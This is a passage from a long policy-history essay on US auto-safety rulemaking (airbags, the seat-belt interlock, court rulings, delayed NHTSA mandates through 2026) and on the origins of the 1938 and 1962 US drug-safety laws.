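The fault lay in the dummy. NHTSA had adopted a Society of Automotive Engineers specification that the society's own subcommittee had said could serve only as a guide. The specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces recorded in the head, and it allowed large differences in how the chest gave way and how the head was built. Two laboratories could therefore crash identical cars with dummies that both met the specification and get different results. NHTSA had promised not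 to penalise a company for a failure caused by the dummy, but its own officials would have decided which failures those were. Peck held that the agency could require companies to invent a safety device but could not also require them to invent the instrument for testing it.

Judge William Miller dissented, arguing that "objective" meant only measurable and that Congress had not required the agency to have a finished test instrument before it issued a standard. The majority seems right about fairness, since companies faced fines for failing a test they couldn't reliably reproduce. Miller warned that the ruling would postpone a promising device indefinitely, but NHTSA fixed the problem with the test dummy fairly quickly. It told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its main focus, and in August 1973, eight months after the judgment, it adopted a better one that GM had helped develop.

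The interlock survived because it did not depend on the dummy. From August 1973, manufacturers were to have three options: full automatic protection, automatic protection in front with lap belts elsewhere, or belts with interlocks. The first two could not be enforced without a valid dummy. Ford argued that the third had to go back to the agency too, because the rule also used the dummy to test the outer front belts. The court answered that the belts could meet an older standard for strength and materials instead (Peck, 1973, *Ford Motor Company, Petitioner, v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*). It added that Ford and others had asked for the interlock and did not object to it now. The manufacturers' main lawsuit had thus left the interlock as their only option for 1974 models.

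### Fourteen months of the interlock

The interlock checked that people sat down before fastening their belts, so a driver could not defeat it by leaving the belt permanently buckled. Unfastening a belt on the road set off a light and a warning sound but did not stop the engine. A driver could restart within three minutes of switching off without repeating the sequence. For emergencies, a switch in the engine compartment overrode the system, but only for one trip at a time.

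The interlock increased belt use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed 606 city drivers of cars with interlocks and 2,246 drivers of cars with the earlier buzzer and light. In the interlock cars, 44 per cent wore both belts and another 9 per cent wore only the lap belt. In the cars with the buzzer and light, 8 per cent wore both and 19 per cent wore only the lap belt. Ford and GM found even higher use among drivers of their own new cars. NHTSA expected use to fall as owners learned to disconnect the interlock, and many did disconnect it, often with help from mechanics.

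Public reaction was very hostile. By 19 October 1973, only weeks into the model year, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters and estimated that over 98 per cent opposed the interlock. The press reported on drivers stranded by malfunctioning interlocks. GM, Chrysler and American Motors had asked NHTSA to drop the requirement because they doubted the device's reliability, and NHTSA had replied that quality control was their responsibility.

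The interlock annoyed millions of drivers every day, and in August 1974 Representative Louis Wyman of New Hampshire proposed banning it in an amendment to a bill on recalls and school buses. The House approved the amendment by 339 votes to 49. The Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar proposal in September, and President Gerald Ford signed the final version on 28 October. In his *Statement by the President* (1974), Ford praised the aim of the interlock but called it "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". The ban became law eleven weeks after the House vote and fourteen months after the interlock requirement took effect.

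The new law also stopped NHTSA from requiring a belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. It made airbags harder to require as well, because any rule requiring something other than belts would have to go to Congress, which could veto it within 60 days. Later that year Congress further weakened the alternatives to airbags by ending the grants it had offered to states that made belt use compulsory.

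### Suspended, restored and rescinded

The interlock made officials more nervous about public opinion. In June 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman called a hearing on the future of Standard 208 and proposed extending the existing options for another year, according to the Department of Transportation (1976). That December he suspended the passive restraint requirement indefinitely. He accepted that the devices were technically and economically feasible but expected widespread public resistance, so he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars to win public support.

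The survey evidence on resistance to airbags was mixed. Chrysler questioned 270 couples, of whom 84 per cent preferred belts and 3 per cent airbags, but it had first given them a list of many disadvantages of airbags and few of belts. GM surveyed 630 recent buyers in 1971, and about half preferred airbags, even after hearing the price. GM did not publish that result at the time.

Brock Adams, Coleman's successor under President Jimmy Carter, dropped the trial within months. His 1977 rule required automatic protection, with either airbags or automatic belts, in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by the 1984 model year. Congress did not use its veto, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule. But in February 1981, within weeks of President Ronald Reagan's inauguration, his Transportation Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule for review because of the car industry's financial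 difficulties. NHTSA had rescinded the requirement by the end of October.

NHTSA explained that the industry had changed its plans. In 1977 the agency had expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags, but manufacturers now intended to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and NHTSA could no longer predict that they would increase belt use enough to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

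The interlock ban had helped create this loophole. In 1974 NHTSA let manufacturers use an ordinary latch on automatic belts if an interlock and buzzer discouraged people from leaving the belts undone. When Congress banned interlocks, the agency dropped that condition but still allowed the latch.

### The Supreme Court and State Farm

Insurers challenged the rescission. Lloyd Cutler, who had negotiated the 1966 act for the carmakers, represented them again at the Supreme Court. He lost in June 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm Mut. Auto* (White, 1983).

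The carmakers wanted courts to review the repeal of a rule as leniently as a decision not to issue one. Justice Byron White replied that the 1966 act treated "establishing" and "revoking" a standard alike, and that an agency reversing itself had to explain why. Under the ordinary test, a court sets aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for instance, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its evidence. The judges could not supply reasons the agency had not given.

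NHTSA failed that test on airbags. It had concluded that people would detach the belts, but it still believed that airbags worked. The agency never mentioned the obvious option in its statement, which was to consider disallowing detachable belts and requiring airbags. All nine justices agreed on this point. According to ACOEL, the Court also observed that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost.

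Only five justices thought the agency had been too quick to dismiss automatic belts. White noted that a detached automatic belt, once refastened, keeps working until somebody detaches it again, so forgetful people would benefit. Surveys had found belt use of 84 per cent in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts, compared with 34 per cent in those with ordinary belts. NHTSA had answered that these cars had interlocks and that their buyers were unusual. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four, found the agency's explanation adequate. He added that a new administration could weigh costs and benefits differently from the last, as long as it obeyed the statute.

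The judgment sent the matter back to NHTSA without restoring the rule, and the agency could still have rescinded the requirement with better reasons. In the longer term, the judgment made repeal harder, because an agency has to address the evidence behind a rule before removing it. Courts still use this test, and Bolinder (2026) examines its role in light of *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

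### Dole's bargain and the buyers

In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a compromise rule. It required manufacturers to phase in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. This gave carmakers a strong reason to campaign for such laws. Insurers and New York State sued again, but the D.C. Circuit left the rule in place in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (1986).

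Dole's plan used the industry's opposition to passive restraints to promote seat belt laws. Many states passed belt laws, but too few of the laws met her conditions, so the passive restraint requirement stayed in force. An amendment to the plan gave manufacturers more time to use ordinary belts on the passenger side if they fitted a driver's airbag. According to the abstract of John Graham's 1989 book on auto safety (NCJRS, 1989), an amendment led to a breakthrough in Detroit's attitude to airbags.

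Manufacturers could still comply by fitting automatic belts, but customers believed airbags were safer, and by the early 1990s driver airbags were helping to sell cars. Iacocca, by then head of Chrysler, had once endorsed the idea that airbags were better suited to capital punishment. According to the abstract, market forces, "if harnessed", work faster than rules that force new technology. The condition matters because most buyers could not choose an airbag until the rule made manufacturers offer some form of automatic protection. The case for the market is stronger outside the United States, since airbags spread through Europe, Canada and Australia because of customer demand, though Albaum attributes that demand to good experience in the United States.

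Congress required airbags only after the market had largely settled on them. A 1991 statute mandated them in cars built from September 1997 and light trucks built from September 1998, replacing a performance standard that had let manufacturers choose among devices.

### Deaths caused by airbags

As passenger airbags became common in the 1990s, they killed some children and small adults, in some cases in minor crashes that would not otherwise have been fatal. An airbag has to inflate fast enough to catch an unbelted adult, and a person who is very close to it takes the full force. NHTSA had insisted since 1970 on protecting people who wore no belt. It tested for this with a dummy the size of an average man, so an airbag could pass the test and still be dangerous to a child.

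The industry had warned of the hazard more than twenty years before the deaths, so regulators and companies knew of it and had some idea of how to reduce it. After GM's report in 1969, Ford described a similar danger to standing children in 1970, and in 1972 researchers working for GM showed that airbags could seriously injure or kill baboons placed too close to them. GM engineers reported the same year that they had reduced the danger with slower inflation, porous fabric and a bag that unrolled from low on the dashboard. Peck listed the problem among those that developers had solved or were working on. However, the standard did not require a test with a child dummy.

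In 1996 NHTSA adopted a plan to reduce the risks from airbags, and in 1997 it allowed a less severe test so that manufacturers could fit less forceful bags. Carmakers joined insurers and safety groups in urging parents to put children in the back seat. In 1998 Congress ordered a new rule to protect people of different sizes while minimising the danger from airbags. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) introduced a more lifelike dummy of a six-year-old child in January 2000. The redesign rule followed in May, and NHTSA said it would use "an entire family of test dummies".

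### Where the time went

The table shows how the date for automatic protection moved.

| Decision | President | First date for automatic protection in new cars |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, July 1969 | Nixon | January 1972 |
| Proposal, May 1970 | Nixon | January 1973 |
| Final rule, November 1970 | Nixon | July 1973 |
| Revised rule, March 1971 | Nixon | August 1973 |
| Interlock option, proposed October 1971 | Nixon | August 1975 |
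| Extension, 1975 | Ford | August 1976 |
| Coleman's suspension, December 1976 | Ford | None |
| Adams's rule, 1977 | Carter | September 1981 |
| Postponement, April 1981 | Reagan | September 1982 |
| Rescission, October 1981 | Reagan | None |
| Dole's rule, July 1984 | Reagan | September 1986 |

The first date slipped by fourteen years and eight months. The agency's early concessions to manufacturers who needed more time added about nineteen months. Nixon's intervention added two years, and the 1975 extension added one more. Coleman's suspension, together with the lead time in the rule that replaced it, added five years. The Reagan administration's reversal, the litigation that followed and Dole's new lead time added another five. Most of the delay therefore came from decisions by presidents and their transportation secretaries, though each new rule also had to allow time for retooling.

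Courts caused less of the delay than the number of lawsuits suggests. The Chrysler ruling led to eight months of work on the test dummy, when the deadline was already more than two years away. The ruling also had an indirect effect, because GM cut its planned production of airbag cars from 100,000 to 50,000 for 1974, citing the late rule, and from a million to 100,000 for 1975. In 1983 the Supreme Court shortened the delay by making the agency reconsider.

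Supporters of airbags thought that delay would lead to many deaths. In 1970, 21 senators and 62 members of the House wrote to the Department of Transportation that airbags would save 20,000 lives. NHTSA's own estimates were lower: one of its analysts calculated 5,700 a year in 1971, and the agency estimated 12,000 in 1977 and 9,000 in 1980. Each year of delay eventually loses about as many lives as the rule would save in a year at full effect. On the 1980 figure, the five years lost after 1981 would have meant about 45,000 more deaths. That is almost certainly too high, because manufacturers were planning to fit detachable belts rather than airbags, and because many people later began to buckle up as a result of state laws. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), say only that the delay "may well have cost lives".

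The carmakers' technical objections were stronger than their critics acknowledged. If every 1974 car had come with airbags, millions of families would have had them before anyone had much experience of them on the road, and the airbags would probably have killed some children. The public might then have turned against airbags as it did against the interlock. The 1970 rule also dropped the requirement for seat belts, on the theory that airbags would replace them, and GM built its first 1,000 airbag cars without belts. Experts now agree with the carmakers that belts and airbags are parts of one system. The carmakers were also right that compulsory belt use was a quick and cheap way to save lives.

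These objections are a better argument for a slower start than for a fourteen-year delay. GM itself had proposed a phased introduction, with 150,000 cars in the 1973 model year and a million in the next. A rule on that schedule would have revealed the danger to children while few cars were affected and engineers could still change the design cheaply. But the agency wanted the rule to cover nearly every car at once, and most of the industry opposed any binding deadline. The large road trial that both sides said they needed did not take place in the 1970s.

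## Vehicle safety rules that Congress ordered after 2000

Apart from the airbag rule, NHTSA issued few important standards in the 1980s and 1990s. Mashaw and Harfst, two lawyers who published a history of the agency in 1990, call the years from 1987 to 2002 its "Ice Age of Rulemaking", and add that no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986 either. Congress responded by ordering NHTSA to write specific rules, often by a set date. It passed eight such statutes between 1991 and 2012, seven of them in 2000 or later, and more in 2015 and 2021.

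### From standards to recalls

Companies could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of its ten rulemaking cases between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a device was feasible. NHTSA could rarely supply it, because it was trying to require devices that hardly any cars had yet. It lost cases on both antilock brakes and passive restraints, though in the Chrysler case the court objected to the crash test, not to airbags themselves.

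Carmakers could also benefit from fighting minor rules. Clarence Ditlow, a safety campaigner, told a Senate subcommittee that an industry executive had once said carmakers opposed even small proposals to keep the agency from getting to "the big ones". The story is second-hand and comes from an opponent of the industry, but it fits how the carmakers behaved.

Recalls did much better in court. NHTSA argued that a safety-related part was defective if more than a trivial number had failed, even if nobody knew why and no one had been hurt, and judges agreed. The 1974 law that banned the seat belt interlock also made manufacturers repair defects for free and gave NHTSA the power to inspect plants and demand documents. The White House was starting to require cost-benefit reviews for standards, but not for recalls. Recalls covered about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970, and more than 39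 million between 1976 and 1980.

Recalls probably saved fewer lives than standards would have. In a 2008 study that Congress funded, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4 per cent, and some of those vehicles were badly maintained rather than badly made. The economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva, however, estimate that a recall cuts accidents in the affected model by about 10 per cent. Even so, a recall only restores a car to its intended design, while a standard can require a safer design.

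The courts were one reason for the retreat, and President Reagan's appointees at NHTSA were another. They seldom rejected a proposed standard openly and instead kept asking for more research. An engineer told the political scientist Marissa Golden that the administrator repeatedly sent back a proposal for child-resistant hooks in rear seats, which would have cost one dollar per car, and asked for a hook that cost 97 cents. Nearly a third of the professional staff left during these years. House Democrats might have forced the agency to act, but John Dingell, who chaired the committee in charge and had Ford's headquarters in his district, stopped them.

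### The dispute over ossification

Mashaw and Harfst's book became a standard citation for the "ossification" thesis, the idea that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many procedures and analyses to rulemaking that agencies can no longer produce the rules expected of them.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis against data on the number and speed of federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and found little support for it. Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that government-wide counts can settle the question, because different agencies' data are hard to compare and nobody has specified how many rules a healthy agency would issue, or how fast.

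The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed their account of NHTSA. He told the Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the agency had kept issuing many regulations after its defeats, that recalls had not risen because of them, and that courts had not struck down an unusual share of its rules across all its cases. But he accepted that output had fallen. NHTSA and its predecessors published an average of 49 final rule documents a year from 1967 to 1976, and 19 a year from 1977 to 1986.

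Mashaw and Harfst argued that most of the later documents had little effect. They relied on two studies that NHTSA published in 2004. The agency could link lives saved to only ten of the 43 standards then in force for cars and light trucks. Seven standards, including Standard 208 on belts and airbags, accounted for 97.5 per cent of the lives that standards saved in 2002, and all seven dated from the early 1970s or before.

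This seems a good answer to Coglianese, because a count of documents gives a small technical correction the same weight as the airbag rule. But lives saved is also an imperfect measure of an agency's effort. The first standards dealt with the most obvious hazards, such as rigid steering columns and weak door latches, so later ones would probably have saved fewer lives even at an agency working at full speed.

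Neither side's figures separate the effect of the courts from that of politics, and Mashaw and Harfst themselves say that the Ice Age had more causes than were necessary to produce it. A firm order with a deadline might have been enough if the main obstacle was an administration that didn't want to regulate. If it was judges, Congress would have had to change how courts review rules, which none of its orders to NHTSA did.

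When NHTSA returned to rulemaking, it mostly required things that manufacturers were already doing, such as installing electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Other rules copied foreign standards. The industry had little reason to sue over these rules, and Mashaw and Harfst call their benefits modest and "perhaps even illusory". That may be slightly too dismissive, since such rules also cover the cheapest models and stop companies from dropping a feature later. Still, they show that a rule can go through quickly because it requires very little change.

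### Tyres and rear cameras

In August 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers, after treads had separated and vehicles had rolled over. Congress responded that same year, in under five months, by passing the first of the post-1999 statutes, the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. The act required manufacturers to report early signs of defects to NHTSA and ordered a rule on warning lights for underinflated tyres.

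The warning light rule took much longer than the act because safety groups sued over NHTSA's first version and a court struck it down as too weak. According to Mashaw and Harfst, this was the agency's only courtroom defeat over a safety rule in the later period. Carmakers had won most of the early cases with the opposite argument, that NHTSA required too much.

The law on rear visibility followed years of campaigning by families of children hit by reversing cars, rather than a comparable scandal. Drivers who reverse out of a driveway can fail to see a small child behind the car, and the driver is often the child's parent. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007 is named after the two-year-old son of one of the campaigners, the paediatrician Greg Gulbransen. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and President George W. Bush signed it.

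Congress allowed three years for the final rule, and NHTSA took about twice as long. The main difficulty was cost. These deaths are a small share of all road deaths, and every new car would need a camera and a screen, so the cost per life saved was higher than the government normally accepts for a safety rule. The Transportation Secretary postponed the deadline several times. Parents and safety groups sued, and NHTSA issued the rule in 2014 while their case was pending. It applied in full to vehicles built from May 2018.

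The cameras seem to have worked. A recent NHTSA evaluation, reported in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on New Study from NHTSA on Rearview Image Requirements* (2026), estimated that they prevent 65.2 per cent of crashes in which a reversing vehicle hits a pedestrian. A reduction that large indicates that drivers do look at the screen. The objection about cost is still unresolved, because it depends on how many such crashes there would be without cameras.

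### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Before Congress required it, carmakers had promised NHTSA that they would make it standard. In 2020 and 2021, members of Congress introduced bills to require it, and Congress included the requirement in the infrastructure act of November 2021. The act required the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards but let it choose the compliance date.

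NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024, two and a half years after the act. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes its requirements. A car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 miles per hour. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and up to 45 for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply.

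The industry began to resist within weeks. In June 2024 its main trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. That November the agency made minor changes, such as correcting an error in one pedestrian test, but denied their other requests (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The association's president called this "a disastrous decision". On 17 January 2025 the association sued in the D.C. Circuit. Three days later Donald Trump returned to office and told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The court has kept the case on hold since that February at the government's request.

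On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to delay the compliance date for its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031 for most manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, from NHTSA, presents the extension as settled, but the current dates stand until the agency has taken comments for 60 days and issued a final rule. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and on the danger of cars braking when nothing is in the way, so it may change more than the dates.

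NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said automatic emergency braking had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group points out that the industry already had more than five years, that about 90 per cent of new cars have some form of the technology, and that NHTSA's parent department is hurrying to approve self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

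Both arguments have gaps. A car with "some form" of emergency braking may fall far short of the 2024 standard, so the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of how hard that standard is to meet. But the 2025 models don't show what manufacturers could build by 2029, because nobody had designed those cars to pass. If no company complied early, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, on NHTSA's estimate.

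This case fits Mashaw and Harfst's account rather well. NHTSA required better systems than most new cars already had, and the industry petitioned, sued and then found a sympathetic administration, much as it had over airbags. A rule that required only the existing systems would probably have met little opposition.

The table compares the rear camera and emergency braking rules described above with a third rule, which requires a seat belt warning for rear passengers. Congress ordered the third rule in 2012. NHTSA finished it in early 2025 and then eased it after manufacturers asked for more flexibility, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

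| Rule | Law | Final rule | Compliance date | Law to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear cameras | Act of 2007 | 2014 | May 2018 | About 10 years |
| Rear seat belt warnings | 2012 | Early 2025 | September 2027, as first issued | About 15 years |
| Emergency braking | November 2021 | May 2024 | September 2029 | Nearly 8 years |
| Emergency braking, with the proposed delay | November 2021 | May 2024 | September 2031 | Nearly 10 years |

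The emergency braking rule came soonest after its law but gave carmakers the longest time to comply. It took less than half as long to issue as the camera rule. With the proposed delay, the two rules would take about equally long to go from law to full compliance.

### What happens when NHTSA misses a deadline

NHTSA usually issues rules late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the agency's progress on the rules and reports required by two transport laws from 2012 and 2015. GAO's *Implementing Leading Practices Could Improve Management of Mandated Rulemakings and Reports* (2022) found that NHTSA had completed 6 of 22 rules by April 2022. All six were late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). NHTSA had delivered all 19 required reports, though nearly all of those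 were late too. Reports don't require public comment or create rules that can be challenged in court, which probably explains much of the difference in completion rates.

NHTSA reports a higher completion rate than GAO does. It told Congress that it had completed 32 of 57 mandated rulemakings by December 2023, and 38 a year later. Of the 57, 11 come from the 2021 act and 46 from the two earlier laws, for which GAO counted fewer than half as many. GAO had left out rulemakings that involved no substantive policy decision or only a minor change. NHTSA has made some progress since 2022, but much of the gap between the two completion rates comes from the easier rulemakings that GAO excluded. NHTSA (2024) reports that it had finished four of the 11 rules ordered in 2021.

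One of the unfinished rules would require new cars to have technology that detects a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for the rule, but by then NHTSA had published only an advance notice. This rule is harder to write than one requiring a camera, because a system that wrongly stops even a very small share of sober drivers would strand many people every day. Congress had also turned quickly against the interlock, an earlier device that could keep people from starting their cars.

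Other orders from 2021 ran late even though they concerned familiar equipment. CBS News reported that NHTSA missed a two-year deadline to act on seat-back strength. Seat backs can collapse in a rear-end crash onto a child sitting behind them. In a November 2025 letter, Senator Markey's office (2025) was still asking about a rule on headlamps.

NHTSA usually explains its delays by saying that it lacks data. When lawmakers complained in 2020 about nearly 20 overdue rules, reports and research projects, it told them that it "initiates a rulemaking when it has sufficient data to do so", according to Claims Journal (2020). This explanation has some merit, because since the Chrysler ruling NHTSA has needed a repeatable test for each standard, and it can't write one until the technology is fairly stable. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) gives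 the example of a safety standard for electric vehicles, which NHTSA first raised in 1991, proposed in 1998 and issued in 2010. The centre concludes that recalls suit fast-changing software better than detailed standards do. That is reasonable for faults that engineers can fix with an update, but a recall cannot make every manufacturer add a sensor that its cars were never designed to have.

Officials and experts also told GAO that an administration's priorities and NHTSA's resources affected the timing of rules. GAO found that NHTSA set milestones for reviewing a draft rule but not consistently for the research and writing that come first, which take much of the time. Some of the delay in getting data may therefore come from the agency's own poor planning.

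A missed deadline also brings little penalty. No official pays a fine, and carmakers continue under the old rules. Members of Congress can hold hearings or write letters, as they have done repeatedly. Courts offer a stronger remedy when Congress has set a date, because judges can enforce it, but they are reluctant to make an agency act without one. The parents who sued over rear cameras had a statutory date to rely on. Even a court case doesn't guarantee that a rule will arrive on time. An Associated Press review that MarketBeat carried in October 2021 found at least 13 overdue rules, and NHTSA had missed some dates after promising in federal court to meet them.

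The agency met its first deadline, in January 1967, because Congress had told it to adapt existing standards and its chief wanted to regulate. Later orders often came without a finished standard to copy, and some fell to administrations that wanted fewer rules. Congress also did not always pay for the extra work. In 2021 NHTSA had $23.8 million for rulemaking out of a budget of $1.1 billion, about 4 per cent less in real terms than in 2012. Its staff grew to 790 in 2024 but had fallen to 554 by January 2026.

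## The drug safety laws of 1938 and 1962

American car safety law relies mainly on standards, but a new medicine needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be sold. Congress created this system in two laws, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 and the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Each made little progress as a bill until a medicine caused a disaster.

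### The 1906 law and the bill to replace it

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government act against adulterated or misbranded medicines, but not against dangerous ones. A drug could be lethal and still legal if it matched its own stated strength and its label was not false. Even false labels were hard to punish. The Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the ban on misbranding did not cover claims to cure disease. Congress extended the ban to those claims the next year, but only if they were "false and fraudulent", so prosecutors had to prove intent to deceive. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics in place of insulin, was tried under the amendment and acquitted.

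Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's consent to a new law in the spring of 1933. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor, introduced the bill on 12 June without reading all of it. This history comes mainly from *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill. Cavers called himself a biased judge, but he documented the votes and hearings closely.

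The drafters had instructions to keep the FDA as a policing body that caught offenders after they broke the law. Cavers thought licensing would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would not have accepted it.

Even the milder bill met five years of resistance. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize a misbranded product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of drug advertising. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticides, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisons in food. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise on advertising, which killed the bill for that Congress. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

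The public heard little about the bill. The *New York Times* apparently put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers blamed this on publishers' fear of losing advertising revenue and, to a lesser extent, on Roosevelt's reluctance to make the bill a priority. The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibition of harmful and worthless products it had little or no power to stop. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". National women's organisations gave the bill its steadiest support.

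### Elixir Sulfanilamide

By June 1937, sulfanilamide, a new treatment for streptococcal infections, was on sale as tablets and powder. That month a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as an antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the first of 633 shipments went out in early September.

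Nobody had tested the product for toxicity, and no law required such testing. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that a few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association. The FDA learned of them three days later and assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons the company had distributed. The remaining six gallons or so killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Estimates at the time were lower. Cavers wrote of at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90.

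The FDA had the legal authority to recover the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir". An elixir is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the agency could seize it as misbranded. It made 25 seizures on that ground. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the agency would have had no legal basis for taking it off the shelves.

### How the new-drug section entered the bill

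Cavers thought the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of Copeland's bills. The FDA would have had a better reason to seize the elixir, but could have done so only once it was on sale. Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill in the short congressional session at the end of 1937. Under this bill, a drug not generally recognised as safe could not enter interstate commerce until the Secretary of Agriculture had found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on 5 May 1938, and a House committee added Chapman's to the main food and drug bill.

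Congress had accepted something close to the licensing that seemed politically impossible in 1933. A manufacturer now had to send the government its safety studies, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how it was made, the proposed label and, on request, samples.

The final text was weaker than Copeland's because it did not require a positive finding before a drug could go on sale. An application took effect automatically after 60 days, or up to 180 if the Secretary extended the period, unless he refused it. A drug could therefore be approved because the regulator was too busy or careless to act. To refuse an application, the Secretary had to hold a hearing and make one of four findings, such as that the safety tests were inadequate.

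Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938. The new-drug section took effect that day, and most of the act took effect a year later. The new-drug section set up a form of premarket approval, which some people now propose for AI models.

### How far the deaths caused the law

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin use the 1938 act to examine the idea that regulation follows tragedy. This "tragedy narrative" competes with capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the industries it governs.

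The 1938 act fits the narrative only in part. The new-drug section clearly came from the disaster, since none of the earlier bills contained it. But Cavers wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and the deaths did not end the old disputes. As late as the spring of 1938, the apple growers persuaded a House committee to let any of more than 80 federal district courts block a regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, said that keeping the 1906 law would be better than accepting this provision. The House passed the bill with the provision on 1 June, and House and Senate negotiators then softened the provision.

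Evidence of a public outcry is also mixed. One mother wrote to Roosevelt about her daughter's death and begged him to prevent such sales, and radio and newspapers carried warnings about the elixir. Yet five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to ask the FDA what had happened to the bill. People evidently knew about the poisonings but knew little about the legislation.

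Officials had to connect the deaths to the law. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility. Walter Campbell, the FDA's chief, blamed the law, though he could have treated the deaths as one firm's negligence. He complained that his agency had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding", and he listed other medicines that had killed or blinded people, including dinitrophenol and cinchophen. He said the only remedy was a comprehensive act requiring all medicines to be safe when used as directed. His description of the 1906 law was accurate, but it also supported a bill that his own staff had helped to write. According to Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's later history of the agency documents many occasions when its officials took opportunities to expand their influence.

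The deaths probably brought the act forward, perhaps by a year or more, and they led to its most important section. Most of the rest of the act came from Copeland, Chapman, the FDA and the women's organisations, who had kept the bill alive while few others were interested.

### An inquiry into prices

The 1962 law, by contrast, grew out of hearings on the prices and marketing of medicines, which Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, opened in 1959. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes an earlier report on antibiotics, which found that three manufacturers made 47.4 per cent of all antibiotics by 1956 and that marketing took between a third and a half of the price.

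Kefauver wanted to shorten drug patents, restrain marketing and lower prices. He also wanted companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. The 1938 act required evidence only of safety.

Opponents removed the patent provisions from Kefauver's bill. President John F. Kennedy's administration then submitted its own version, which officials had prepared at a secret meeting with senators and the drug industry, without Kefauver's knowledge. Xconomy's *The Enduring Success of a Healthcare Radical* reports that this version also gutted his safety and effectiveness provisions, and that he attacked the industry and its "acolytes" in a furious speech.

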